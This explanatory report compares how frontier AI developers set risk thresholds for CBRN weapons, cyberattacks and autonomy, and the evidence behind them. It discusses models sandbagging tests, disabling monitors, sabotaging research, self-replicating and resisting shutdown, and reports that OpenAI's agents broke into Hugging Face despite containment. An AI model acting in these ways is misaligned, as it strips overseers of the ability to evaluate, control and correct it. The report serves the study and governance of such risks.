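# Setting AI risk thresholds for CBRN, cyber and autonomy when the evidence differs

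## What does a risk threshold decide, and how can standards differ?

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer explains how it will keep the most serious risks from its most capable models at a level it finds acceptable. ("Frontier" is the industry's word for the strongest general-purpose models of the day.) The developer names the catastrophes, describes the abilities that would bring a model closer to causing one, and commits to tests and protective measures. The thresholds are the lines at which the developer's duties change. A model below a threshold is released with ordinary precautions, but once a model crosses it, the developer must do more testing, strengthen safeguards or, in some cases, halt.

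*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) divides a safety framework into four parts: identifying how a model could lead to catastrophe, gathering evidence about what the model can do, setting the safety measures required at each level of ability, and making sure the company follows its own rules. It also notes that there is no universal standard of "acceptable" risk, so each developer picks its own.

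Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed within months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, the research organisation that introduced the idea, listed twelve companies with frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Magic, Naver, G42 and Cohere. The practice began voluntarily but now has some legal backing. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to set measurable risk tiers. OpenAI wrote a separate document for these legal duties, but OpenAI (2026) described its older Preparedness Framework as still the foundation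 of its approach.

These standards keep changing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, is the ninth version in under three years. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI has been rewriting the framework since August 2026. The April 2025 version remains in force until OpenAI releases a new one.

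### The if-then commitment

In most frameworks, the developer commits to taking certain measures before going further if a model can do a certain thing. For example, OpenAI commits, roughly paraphrased, to tightening its security and putting protections against misuse in place before it releases a model that can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological weapon. For more extreme abilities, the measures must start earlier, while the model is still in development. OpenAI has not yet specified safeguards for that level, and it says that if a model reaches it, it will halt further development until it has.

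If-then commitments are attractive because a company can set the condition years before anyone knows whether it will be met. Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) makes this case for an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It argues that agreeing on a trigger in advance keeps developers from paying for safeguards too early or adopting them too late.

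Standards also differ in how firmly they commit a developer to act once a threshold is crossed. Anthropic's original policy included a promise to pause if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. The current version separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic states that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", because a careful developer that stops alone may leave AI development to careless ones. Even if that argument is right, a recommendation binds a developer less than a duty does, and the word "threshold" is used for rules that trigger either.

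### Why developers draw the line at capability

Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and a risk threshold can be a number of that kind. Aviation regulators, for example, set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, which they can check against decades of flights. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares this approach with three alternatives. Developers could base thresholds on the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to risk, since a small model may be dangerous and a large one harmless. They could also base them on outcomes, by starting from a catastrophe and asking whether the model would make it possible, or on capability, which is what the model is able to do.

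Developers have mostly settled on capability thresholds because they can test what a model does in a laboratory but cannot yet reliably estimate how many people it will kill. They lack historical data and do not know all the ways such systems fail. However, capability is only one part of risk. A capability threshold leaves out who has access to the model, what those people want, and what defences they would meet. Two companies with equally capable models can pose very different risks if one of them publishes its model for anyone to download.

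### Two thresholds in sequence

That gap is why frameworks need another test after the capability test. In its June 2025 report, the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes the two tests. An "enabling capability threshold" marks an ability that could lead to extreme harm if the developer released the model with no additional safeguards. An "acceptable training or deployment threshold" is the limit on residual risk, the danger that remains once the safeguards are in place. This limit is commonly called a "residual risk threshold".

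Crossing a capability threshold doesn't forbid anything by itself. It shifts the assessment from what the model can do to what could still go wrong with protections in place. OpenAI, for example, first runs automated tests with scores fixed in advance and gathers the results in a Capabilities Report. An internal panel of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reads the report and decides that the model has crossed the threshold, that it hasn't, or that it needs deeper investigation. If the model has crossed it, staff prepare a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could still occur, the measure that blocks each one and how well that measure performed in tests, and assesses the residual risk. The panel then recommends release, more testing or stronger protections, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

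The capability line is fairly concrete, but the residual-risk line is not. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Amazon, as quoted by the Frontier Model Forum, says safeguards should "appropriately mitigate" it. Neither wording includes a probability. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance and so do not amount to much of a commitment. That objection seems right, because anyone can check afterwards whether a model passed a capability test, but an outsider has little basis for disputing a company's judgement that it has sufficiently minimized a risk.

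### The three domains

Developers apply risk thresholds mainly to CBRN, cyber and autonomy, though not every company covers all three.

Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats come from people who might use a model to build weapons of mass destruction that only well-resourced groups could build before. Cyber threats come from people who might use a model to find software flaws and attack critical systems faster, at greater scale or with less skill. Autonomy risk comes from what a model does itself, such as automating AI research, copying itself, sabotaging work or escaping human control. The most extreme case is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system.

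The Frontier Model Forum argued in June 2025 that CBRN and cyber threats have historical precedents, while autonomy risks are "entirely novel" and lack established methods of assessment. A year later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The Forum's distinction between domains with precedents and those without is a little too neat, even as a description of 2025. The precedents in biology and computing are attacks by people who had no frontier model. Analysts can use them to estimate how bad such events get and roughly how often people attempt them, but not how much a model adds. New kinds of threat can also arise in the older domains. OpenAI reserves its "Critical" level, in every category it tracks, for new kinds of threat "with no ready precedent", and in biology that means helping an expert develop a dangerous agent that has never existed. The Forum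 is right that analysts have different starting points. They can assess bioweapon risk by starting from a known kind of attacker with a known kind of goal, whereas to assess the risk of a model sabotaging its developer's research, they also have to argue that the goal exists.

For weapons and cyberattacks, developers need to assess uplift, which is how much using the model improves a person's ability to cause harm. Uplift has to be measured against a baseline, the tools and level of risk that the developer compares the model with. The risk a model adds beyond the baseline is its marginal risk, and developers disagree about which baseline is fair. Autonomy also raises the question of propensity, which is what a model tends to do, as distinct from what it is able to do. A test of ability alone would give the same score to a model that can disable its monitoring but is never inclined to try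 and one that tries at the first opportunity, even though the two pose different problems.

### Four things "a different standard" can mean

People who say that developers hold autonomy to a different standard from biology may mean any of four things.

Standards can differ in risk tolerance, which is how large a harm the developer will accept and at what probability. OpenAI uses one definition of severe harm for all its categories: the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. That definition sets the severity but doesn't specify an acceptable probability. The severity can also vary with the purpose of the document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for regulators, includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

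Another is the capability that triggers action, and a third is the set of safeguards that the developer must then apply. Both vary across OpenAI's categories even though the definition of severe harm does not. These are its requirements at the "High" level, the lower of its two:

| Category | Capability that triggers action | Safeguards required |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Meaningful help to a novice in creating a known threat, against a baseline of 2021 tools | Stronger security; protection against misuse before external release |
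| Cybersecurity | Automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Stronger security; protection against misuse before external release; protection against a misaligned model for large-scale internal use |
| AI self-improvement | The same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, against a 2024 baseline | Stronger security |

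The cyber row includes protection against a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, but the self-improvement row does not. OpenAI explains that a skilled hacking model with enough independence could get past the sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) and monitoring that contain it, and so undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. The "High" level for self-improvement is more of an early warning, a point by which OpenAI wants its larger safety investments well under way.

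The remaining sense is the burden of proof, meaning who must show what, and how firmly, before the developer treats a model as above or below a threshold. It is the easiest to overlook because companies tend to set it case by case. In precautionary classification, a developer treats a model as above a threshold because it cannot rule that out, even without direct evidence that the model has crossed it. OpenAI reports that it has sometimes done this. Anthropic recommends that developers make "a strong argument" for safety at each of its thresholds, but what counts as strong varies by threshold. Where sabotage by a misaligned model is merely plausible, a fairly simple argument that relies on the model's limited abilities may be enough at first. Once models can automate AI research, Anthropic calls for very high standards of evidence, because the models may by then have produced or tampered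 with much of that evidence.

The evidence also differs in kind. For biology, a developer can run an experiment with volunteers. For misalignment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) offers a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. One of its eight claims is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". In February, Anthropic (2026) judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automated research, but conceded that such judgements were becoming "more subjective than we would like".

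### One model, two domains

To illustrate the separation, suppose the developer of an invented model, Heron, has one rule for every domain: in any year, Heron may add at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of an event that kills a thousand people or more. The figures that follow are also invented.

In biology, a model crosses the capability threshold if it gives uplift to novices. The developer recruits people with basic laboratory training, gives half of them Heron and the other half only a search engine, and tests them on harmless stand-ins for the dangerous steps. The Heron group does much better, so Heron has crossed the threshold. Specialists combine this result with what they know of past attacks and estimate the risk without safeguards at about 1 in 500 a year. Parts of the estimate are guesses, especially the number of would-be attackers, but the trial and past attacks give it some basis. Safeguards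 must cut the risk by 95 per cent to bring it down to 1 in 10,000. The developer installs filters that block dangerous requests, vets the biologists who need exemptions, and pays outsiders to try to break the filters.

In autonomy, the trigger is Heron's ability to work unattended for days on the code that trains its successor. This danger does not depend on a malicious user, so a trial with volunteers would not measure it. The developer instead tests Heron's propensity to sabotage and sees none, though Heron may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. The specialists' estimates of the risk range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000.

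If the risk is at the bottom of that range, Heron is ten times safer than the rule requires and needs no extra safeguards. If it is at the top, the developer must cut the risk a hundredfold. The limit is 1 in 10,000 either way, so what the developer has to do depends on who bears the burden of proof. If Heron counts as safe until someone demonstrates danger, the developer can carry on as before. If the developer must show that Heron is safe, it has to plan for a risk of 1 in 100, with safeguards very different from the biological ones. A filter on users' requests would do almost nothing here, so the developer would need a sandbox, narrow permissions, a log of every action, and human review of each change to the training code.

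If the developer takes the cautious course, a critic could fairly say that it sets a stricter burden of proof for autonomy than for biology, but not that it tolerates less harm from autonomy.

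## How do developers choose which risks get a threshold?

Heron's developer had already decided to include both biology and autonomy in its framework. Real developers have to decide which risks to include before they write any thresholds. A company may still work hard on a risk it leaves out, but outsiders then have no promise to hold it to.

Developers usually list the risks that get a threshold but say little about how they chose them. OpenAI explains its criteria more fully than most.

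### OpenAI's five criteria

Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI applies binding thresholds and regular tests to three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Five other areas are Research Categories, meaning they could contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria for tracking. These are long-range autonomy, autonomous replication and adaptation, sandbagging (deliberately underperforming in tests), undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons.

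OpenAI tracks a capability only if it creates a risk that meets all five of these criteria:

- Plausible: it is possible to trace a causal path from the capability to a severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests whose results closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could reach the bar that OpenAI sets for every category, in casualties or in economic damage.
- Net new: with existing tools, such as those of 2021, the same kind of attacker could not cause the harm at that scale or for that cost.
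- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to repair it.

OpenAI says it drew partly on Meta's framework. The current version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, has four criteria that closely match OpenAI's, but measurability is not one of them. Meta asks for something similar under "plausible", which calls for a threat scenario it can simulate. Most of the surprising results below follow from OpenAI's choice to make measurability a separate criterion.

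### Five risks against the criteria

OpenAI announces which category each risk belongs to but does not publish a score for each criterion. Its stated reasons allow a rough reconstruction:

| Risk | Plausible | Measurable | Severe | Net new | Instantaneous or irremediable | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for novices | Yes | Tracked |
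| Nuclear weapons | Partly: materials and equipment are hard to get | Not outside classified settings | Yes | Yes, for a small group | Yes | Research |
| Cyberattack | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in scale and cost | Immediate, though often repairable | Tracked |
| AI self-improvement | Yes, according to OpenAI | Yes for the pace of research, less clearly for the harm | Indirectly | Yes | Potentially irremediable | Tracked |
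| Autonomous replication | Unsettled | Not yet | Yes, by definition | Yes | Probably, if the model resists shutdown | Research |

Biological weapons meet the criteria for a threshold most easily. States have built them without AI, so the new risk would be a novice being able to make one. OpenAI has tests for five stages of making a weapon, which it calls ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. The tests cover practical matters such as how to troubleshoot a laboratory process and whether the model can use outside tools, for example to order precursor materials online.

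OpenAI puts biological and chemical weapons in the same category but prioritizes biological tests because the potential harm is greater. It uses the results as indicators for both risks, so a model can reach the chemical weapons threshold based on a biology test. OpenAI evidently accepts a proxy when it considers the two risks similar enough.

Cyberattack fits the criteria less well. Criminals and governments attack computers every day with existing tools, so the risk can be new only in the volume and cost of attacks. At its lower threshold, OpenAI worries that a model will automate existing kinds of attack and upset the balance between attackers and defenders. Victims can also recover from many attacks by restoring their backups and patching the flaw. That doesn't disqualify the risk, because the fifth criterion requires harm to be immediate or irremediable, not both. OpenAI is actively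 using the category, and in September 2026 its *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model the company had placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity.

In April 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities from the risks it tracks to those it researches. It explained that basic design information is public, but the expertise needed to build a working weapon is extensive and classified, so nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. A builder would also need fissile material and specialised equipment, which a chatbot cannot supply.

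The physical barriers to building nuclear and radiological weapons suggest that the risk is lower, whereas the classification of relevant information suggests only that OpenAI can't assess the risk. Severity played no part in OpenAI's decision to demote these risks. It expects nuclear risks to be substantially more severe than radiological ones and therefore gives them priority in its research, but neither has a binding threshold. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse high-risk questions about building such weapons, and it tests the refusals.

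### How OpenAI split "model autonomy"

Until April 2025, OpenAI had a single category called Model Autonomy. It divided this into three parts and tracked only one of them.

OpenAI kept the part about AI self-improvement, which is a model's ability to speed up AI research, including research on its own successors. OpenAI calls this a "distinct plausible, net new, and potentially irremediable risk". Capabilities could advance so fast that the company lost track of them, with severe consequences that are hard to predict. OpenAI also has separate tests for this ability, which made it practical to treat self-improvement separately.

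OpenAI made long-range autonomy a Research Category. It defines this as the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions that amounts to one of its tracked threats, such as a cyberattack, without a person directing it. This can include manipulating people where the plan requires it. The category is odd because the harm always belongs to another category, and autonomy makes that harm easier to cause. OpenAI allows for this, explaining that some Research Categories cover abilities that cause no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards on everything else. Sandbagging is a clear example, since a model that hides its skill in biology makes the results of the biology test unreliable.

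OpenAI also assigned autonomous replication and adaptation to research rather than tracking it. The category covers a model that can survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit crimes that together cause severe harm. Under OpenAI's definition, the model must do all this without using the abilities OpenAI already tracks. If a model copied itself to a rented server and then hacked a bank, for example, the hacking would fall under cybersecurity. That leaves models that do enormous damage without hacking anything or building a weapon, and it is hard to describe in detail how that would happen. OpenAI judged that the threat models for both long-range autonomy and replication were not mature enough for the scrutiny that tracked risks receive, but left open the possibility of tracking them later.

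OpenAI arguably applied its measurability criterion more leniently to self-improvement than to replication. The criterion calls for tests that closely track the potential for severe harm. A test of research engineering tracks how fast AI research might go, but not whether faster research would lead to disaster. OpenAI could reply that it should watch the pace of research because its oversight will fail if progress outruns it. That is sensible, but a similar argument could support a replication test. A laboratory can check whether a model is able to rent a server, copy its own files there and earn money to pay the bill, without knowing what the copy would do next.

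### Why persuasion disappeared

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from 2023, also tracked persuasion. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025 and did not add it to the framework's research list. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company now handles the risk through its Model Spec (which describes how its models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. In the framework itself, OpenAI argues that many of the problems need society-wide solutions and that persuasion risks do not meet its definition of severe harm.

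The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called this the big change he was "definitely not okay with". He accepts that society needs to respond to many aspects of persuasion but does not think this excuses OpenAI from preparing. He points to the Critical level in the framework's first version, which described a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest.

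OpenAI's argument works for the influence campaigns it currently investigates, which are seldom anything like a mass-casualty event. But OpenAI's earlier threshold described a model with so much power over people that it could cause almost any of the other harms on the list by finding someone to carry them out. If such a model seems impossible, the risk fails the plausibility criterion rather than the severity criterion, and a threat model that needs more work usually becomes a Research Category.

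### Criteria that leave out measurement

In its June 2025 report on how its members choose risks, the Frontier Model Forum names four features that make a risk suitable for a frontier safety framework:

- Heightened marginal risk: the model is more than an equally effective substitute for existing tools such as search engines.
- Severity and scale: many people suffer serious harm, or the economic damage runs to tens of billions of dollars.
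- Credibility: there is a believable path to extreme harm, even if the event is unlikely.
- Velocity and irreversibility: the harm could come at once, with little warning, or could be impossible to reverse.

The Forum's list matches OpenAI's except that it sets a lower bar for economic damage and leaves out measurability. The omission matters most for autonomy. The Forum describes autonomous behaviour as a risk without established methods of assessment, yet names it as one of the three domains on which its members are converging. It could hardly have included autonomy on those terms if it had required risks to be measurable.

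However, the Forum also notes that developers have limited evidence about how these harms might come about, and it warns against becoming "overly speculative". It therefore says that a path to disaster has to be credible, though developers don't need a test for it yet.

Meta's framework covers chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control. For weapons and cyberattacks, Meta names the catastrophe and works backwards to the abilities that would make it possible. For loss of control, it considers many catastrophes not reasonably foreseeable, so instead of listing them it identifies two controls that would have to fail first, the ability to evaluate a model before release and the ability to monitor it in operation. Meta can test whether a model recognises an evaluation and changes its behaviour, or whether it can disable a monitor, without predicting what the model would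 do afterwards.

Meta's approach depends on the assumption that if people permanently lose control of a powerful system, catastrophic harm will eventually follow, because no system can be relied on to work as intended forever. That is a reasonable basis for a precaution, but it doesn't establish how likely the harm is or how soon it would come. Meta also gives some weight to measurability. It concentrates on the outcomes for which it has "more mature, measurable threat models" and leaves others, which it concedes may be similarly important, for further research.

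### What Google, Anthropic and Shanghai cover

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026), which applies to Google DeepMind's models, covers the widest range of risks of the American frameworks. Its misuse section includes all four kinds of CBRN weapon, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A separate section groups misalignment with machine-learning research and development, which OpenAI calls AI self-improvement.

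Most of Google's thresholds are Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could contribute to severe harm. Version 3.1 adds Tracked Capability Levels for risks that are significant but less than severe. (These are levels within a domain and are unrelated to OpenAI's Tracked Categories.) There are two so far. One covers help with CBRN attacks that would do significant harm. The other covers stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to get around basic oversight and work out the details of its own deployment. A model that reaches a Tracked level gets a residual-risk assessment, and one that reaches a Critical level also gets a safety case.

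Google combines misalignment and AI research ability into a single series of rising risk levels. At the stealth level, misalignment begins to be a concern, and Google makes periodic assessments that also cover its own risky internal uses of the model. Once models can substantially speed up or automate AI research, Google expects the danger to become severe and applies stronger measures. OpenAI put roughly the same abilities on two different lists.

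Google calls its manipulation threshold "exploratory" and warns that it may change substantially. It agrees with OpenAI that society has defences against manipulation and notes that the harm would build up more slowly than in other domains. Google concludes that very costly security would be excessive, but it still sets a threshold and recommends the same security level for manipulation as for CBRN and cyber.

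Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy, also from April 2026, has a shorter list of four thresholds: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, opportunities for high-stakes sabotage, and automated research in important fields. Anthropic updated the policy twice over the following two months without adding a category, though it revised the threshold for novel weapons in May.

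Anthropic's table of thresholds has no row for cyberattacks or for nuclear or radiological weapons. Once a model can automate research, Anthropic recommends a strong argument that no user, even one backed by a leading state, will become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm with it, which would include harm through hacking. But a model could become very good at hacking well before it could replace Anthropic's researchers, and until then no threshold in the table would apply to that ability. One possible reason for leaving out cyberattacks is that few would meet the policy's unusually high bar for catastrophic risk, which covers such things as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems".

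Anthropic's sabotage threshold also depends on more than capability. A model meets it only if people rely on it heavily and give it extensive access to sensitive assets, so the same model could meet the threshold inside an AI company but not elsewhere. For automated research, the fields of concern include energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI. Anthropic tests only AI research for now, partly because this is "more tractable to assess". Ease of measurement therefore influences which risks Anthropic tests for, but it doesn't stop Anthropic from naming risks that are harder to measure.

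In China, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the safety organisation Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in 2025. For each risk, it sets a red line at an intolerable level and a yellow line as an early warning. The laboratory applied these lines to seven areas: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled autonomous AI research, strategic deception and scheming, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. The last four concern a model's own behaviour. They include self-replication, which has its own red and yellow lines here but which OpenAI left in research.

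The frameworks line up as follows:

| Framework | Weapons | Cyber | Autonomy and control | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | Biological and chemical tracked; nuclear and radiological in research | Tracked | Self-improvement tracked; long-range autonomy, replication, sandbagging and undermining safeguards in research | Handled outside the framework |
| Anthropic, version 3.1 | Chemical and biological, known and novel | No row | Sabotage; automated research | No row |
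| Google, version 3.1 | All four CBRN types | Yes | Stealth and situational awareness; machine-learning research | Exploratory threshold |
| Meta, version 2 | Chemical and biological | Yes, including mass fraud | Loss of the ability to evaluate or monitor | No domain of its own |
| Shanghai, 2025 | Biological and chemical | Yes | AI research, deception, self-replication, collusion | Yes |

Every developer here covers biological weapons and the automation of AI research in some form. They agree much less about whether to cover nuclear weapons and manipulation. Some of this disagreement is only about labels. Meta has no domain for manipulation, but its cyber section covers scams on a huge scale, in which an AI system picks victims, wins their trust over long conversations and moves the money. OpenAI would presumably classify much of that as persuasion.

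### Risks that European law puts on the list

A company that signs the European Union's Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, gives up some of this freedom. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories must always assess four risks: CBRN threats, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. They are also expected to look for other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights.

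The Code applies no maturity test to the four risks. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that deals with the most capable models, invokes the precautionary principle particularly for risks where the scientific data do not yet permit a complete assessment. Under OpenAI's criterion, by contrast, a shortage of good tests keeps a risk off the tracked list. The Code allows the depth of scrutiny to vary with the size of the risk, so a developer need not examine manipulation as closely as biological risk, but it must address both.

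OpenAI's response gives some idea of what such an obligation can achieve. In May 2026, thirteen months after it dropped persuasion, the company published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, its document for regulators, which covers all four risks on the European list. The framework brings back harmful manipulation but describes no capability levels for it. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and still believes that monitoring after release will do more good than testing before it. The framework does describe levels for loss of control, though most are provisional.

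The CBRN category covers all four kinds of threat in name, but its two upper levels mention only biological and chemical ones. For nuclear and radiological weapons, OpenAI repeats that it cannot fully study the danger outside a classified setting. These risks are in the document because of the law, but the law does not provide a way to measure them. Still, the Commission can now ask about the document's entry on manipulation, which OpenAI's older framework lacks.

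### Does the criterion exempt what nobody can measure?

A measurability criterion depends on the state of the science as much as on the danger. If two risks were equally likely and equally deadly but only one had a good test, that one would get a binding threshold and the other would not until a test existed. A critic could also argue that the criterion gives developers an incentive not to develop tests. If OpenAI developed a reliable test for autonomous replication, it would remove an obstacle to tracking that risk. Tracking would then require OpenAI to test major releases and perhaps delay some of them, which it can avoid as long as no reliable test exists.

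There is a good argument for OpenAI's position. If nobody can tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, the threshold either never triggers anything or triggers whenever someone senior is worried. A company that promised to halt at such a threshold could not tell when the promise applied, and the public might be more reassured than it should be.

OpenAI also does not simply ignore what it cannot measure. For each Research Category, OpenAI undertakes to develop the threat model, advance the science of measurement and publish summaries of its findings where feasible. Its Safety Advisory Group receives periodic reviews and can recommend a change to the framework. Some of the categories come with safeguards too:

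- For long-range autonomy, a model that reaches High or Critical in any Tracked Category needs a safeguards report on misalignment.
- For sandbagging, testers must find a method that overcomes it or assume a cautious upper limit for the model's true ability.
- For undermining safeguards, the case for a High or Critical model's safety has to hold up even if the model tries to defeat its protections.

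These consequences are real, and they answer the objection that these risks are exempt fairly well for abilities that make a tracked risk worse. A model as capable as Astra already meets the condition about High or Critical capability. The consequences are a weaker answer for dangers that stand alone. For replication, OpenAI's only listed response is to make it a Tracked Category. For nuclear and radiological weapons, it would heighten safeguards in consultation with the US government. OpenAI also heads the whole column "Potential response", which leaves it considerable discretion.

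The complaint about incentives is harder to answer. OpenAI sets no deadline or budget for its research duties and does not say what result would be enough to promote a category. A company that meant to do the work could easily publish a date by which it expects to have a usable test. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether the science is slow or the company is neglecting it. For nuclear risks, governments already hold the missing knowledge, so OpenAI needs cleared partners more than a scientific breakthrough. It says it will consult American national security officials.

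A threshold can still be useful when the risk is hard to measure. Google labels a threshold exploratory and keeps it on the list while the science develops. Its stealth level applies when Google "cannot rule out" that a model could significantly undermine human control, so weak evidence is a reason to act. Meta tests whether existing controls fail. Both methods will produce some false alarms. When the harm may be irreversible, accepting them seems a better default than waiting for a good test, provided that the early safeguards are light enough to impose on suspicion alone.

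OpenAI has tightened its safeguards on autonomous models without promoting long-range autonomy to a Tracked Category. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes safety cases, training without live internet access, and monitoring of every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. However, OpenAI tightened these protections after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and a threshold is meant to bring in safeguards before harm occurs. It is uncertain whether tracking autonomy would have prevented the breach, since the agents got out even though cybersecurity was already a Tracked Category with a rule on misaligned models in large-scale internal use.

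## How good is the evidence on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk?

All five frameworks compared above cover chemical and biological weapons. The evidence on how much a model adds to the danger is much more limited than the historical record on the weapons, and nearly all of it is less than three years old.

### The wording of the thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compares six developers' thresholds and identifies a common core. A model crosses the main threshold if it makes people with limited scientific expertise significantly more able to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats than they would be with the other resources available to them. Several developers add a threshold for helping experts create weapons that do not yet exist. The Forum collected the Amazon, Google and Microsoft wordings below in May 2025.

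| Developer | Help for people with little expertise | Help for experts, or with novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices with a basic technical background to create known biological or chemical threats | Enables an expert to develop a "highly dangerous novel threat vector", or completes the whole production cycle of a biological threat without human intervention |
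| Anthropic | Can "significantly help" people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain, and deploy, weapons with serious potential for catastrophe | Can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit |
| Amazon | Expert-level, interactive instruction that enables a non-expert to "reliably produce and deploy" a CBRN weapon | None listed |
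| Google | Can "significantly assist" an actor with few resources, substantially increasing the ability to cause mass casualties | None listed |
| Microsoft | "Significantly lowers the barriers" that would stop a person with little skill from making and using a known CBRN weapon | Gives meaningful uplift to an expert developing a highly dangerous novel threat |

Each of these wordings depends on a word such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers have to use their own judgement about what it means. Developers also choose different baselines. OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021, while Amazon compares it with whatever the public can use today. Suppose a novice has a 2 per cent chance of completing some task with 2021 tools, 10 per cent with existing chatbots and 11 per cent with a new model. The new model gives more than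 a fivefold uplift against OpenAI's baseline and almost none against Amazon's. The Forum points out that a moving baseline can hide a growing danger in this way, but also worries that a fixed one will become less useful as the world changes.

Anthropic has changed its higher threshold the most. In May 2025 it asked whether a model could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. In May 2026 it revised the threshold, saying it wanted to match more closely the threat it is concerned about. It now asks whether a team with millions of dollars and several recent PhDs could use the model in place of one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The resulting weapon must also be capable of causing an event comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The new wording is more precise but harder to test, since nobody can run an ordinary experiment in which a funded team designs a pandemic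 weapon.

To place a model against the threshold for novices, a developer would need to know:

- how often people at that skill level succeed at each stage of making a weapon without the model
- how often they succeed with it
- whether success at separate stages adds up to a usable weapon
- how large an improvement counts as significant.

Even complete answers would only establish uplift. To estimate the risk, the developer would also need to know how many people would attempt an attack, how many of them would be arrested or fail to get materials, and how many people the rest would kill.

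### The record of attacks

Past incidents are useful mainly for the questions about attackers and casualties. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) takes its figures from a database of CBRN incidents involving non-state actors. The paper counts only plots with an apparent intent to release an agent, which excludes vague early plans and weapons held only as a threat.

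| Weapon | Plots | Agent actually used | 100 or more casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 387 | 214 (55%) | 11 (3%) |
| Biological | 89 | 23 (26%) | None; four had 10 or more |
| Radiological | 42 | 3 (7%) | None; one had 50 |

The chemical row contains enough cases to give a rough idea of how often such plots succeed, but the other two rows do not. When something has happened zero times in 89 attempts, a common statistical rule of thumb puts the highest plausible rate at about 3 in 89, or a little over 3 per cent. For the 42 radiological plots, the same rule gives about 7 per cent. A developer can't use these counts to tell whether the chance of an attack that kills thousands is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000.

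A count also depends on which events the database includes. In 1984, members of a religious commune in Oregon made about 750 people ill by contaminating restaurant food. Nobody died, but if illnesses count as casualties, the attack exceeds the threshold of 100, and the zero in the biological row cannot be correct for all of modern history.

The best-known case is Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult with trained scientists. Its 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands, but its earlier attempts to spread biological agents caused no known deaths. People who doubt the danger from AI can argue that if an organisation with those resources failed at biology, a lone novice with a chatbot will fail too. Others can reply that the cult made mistakes a good adviser might have corrected. The case supports both readings because nobody in 1995 had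 such an adviser.

### Question sets and written plans

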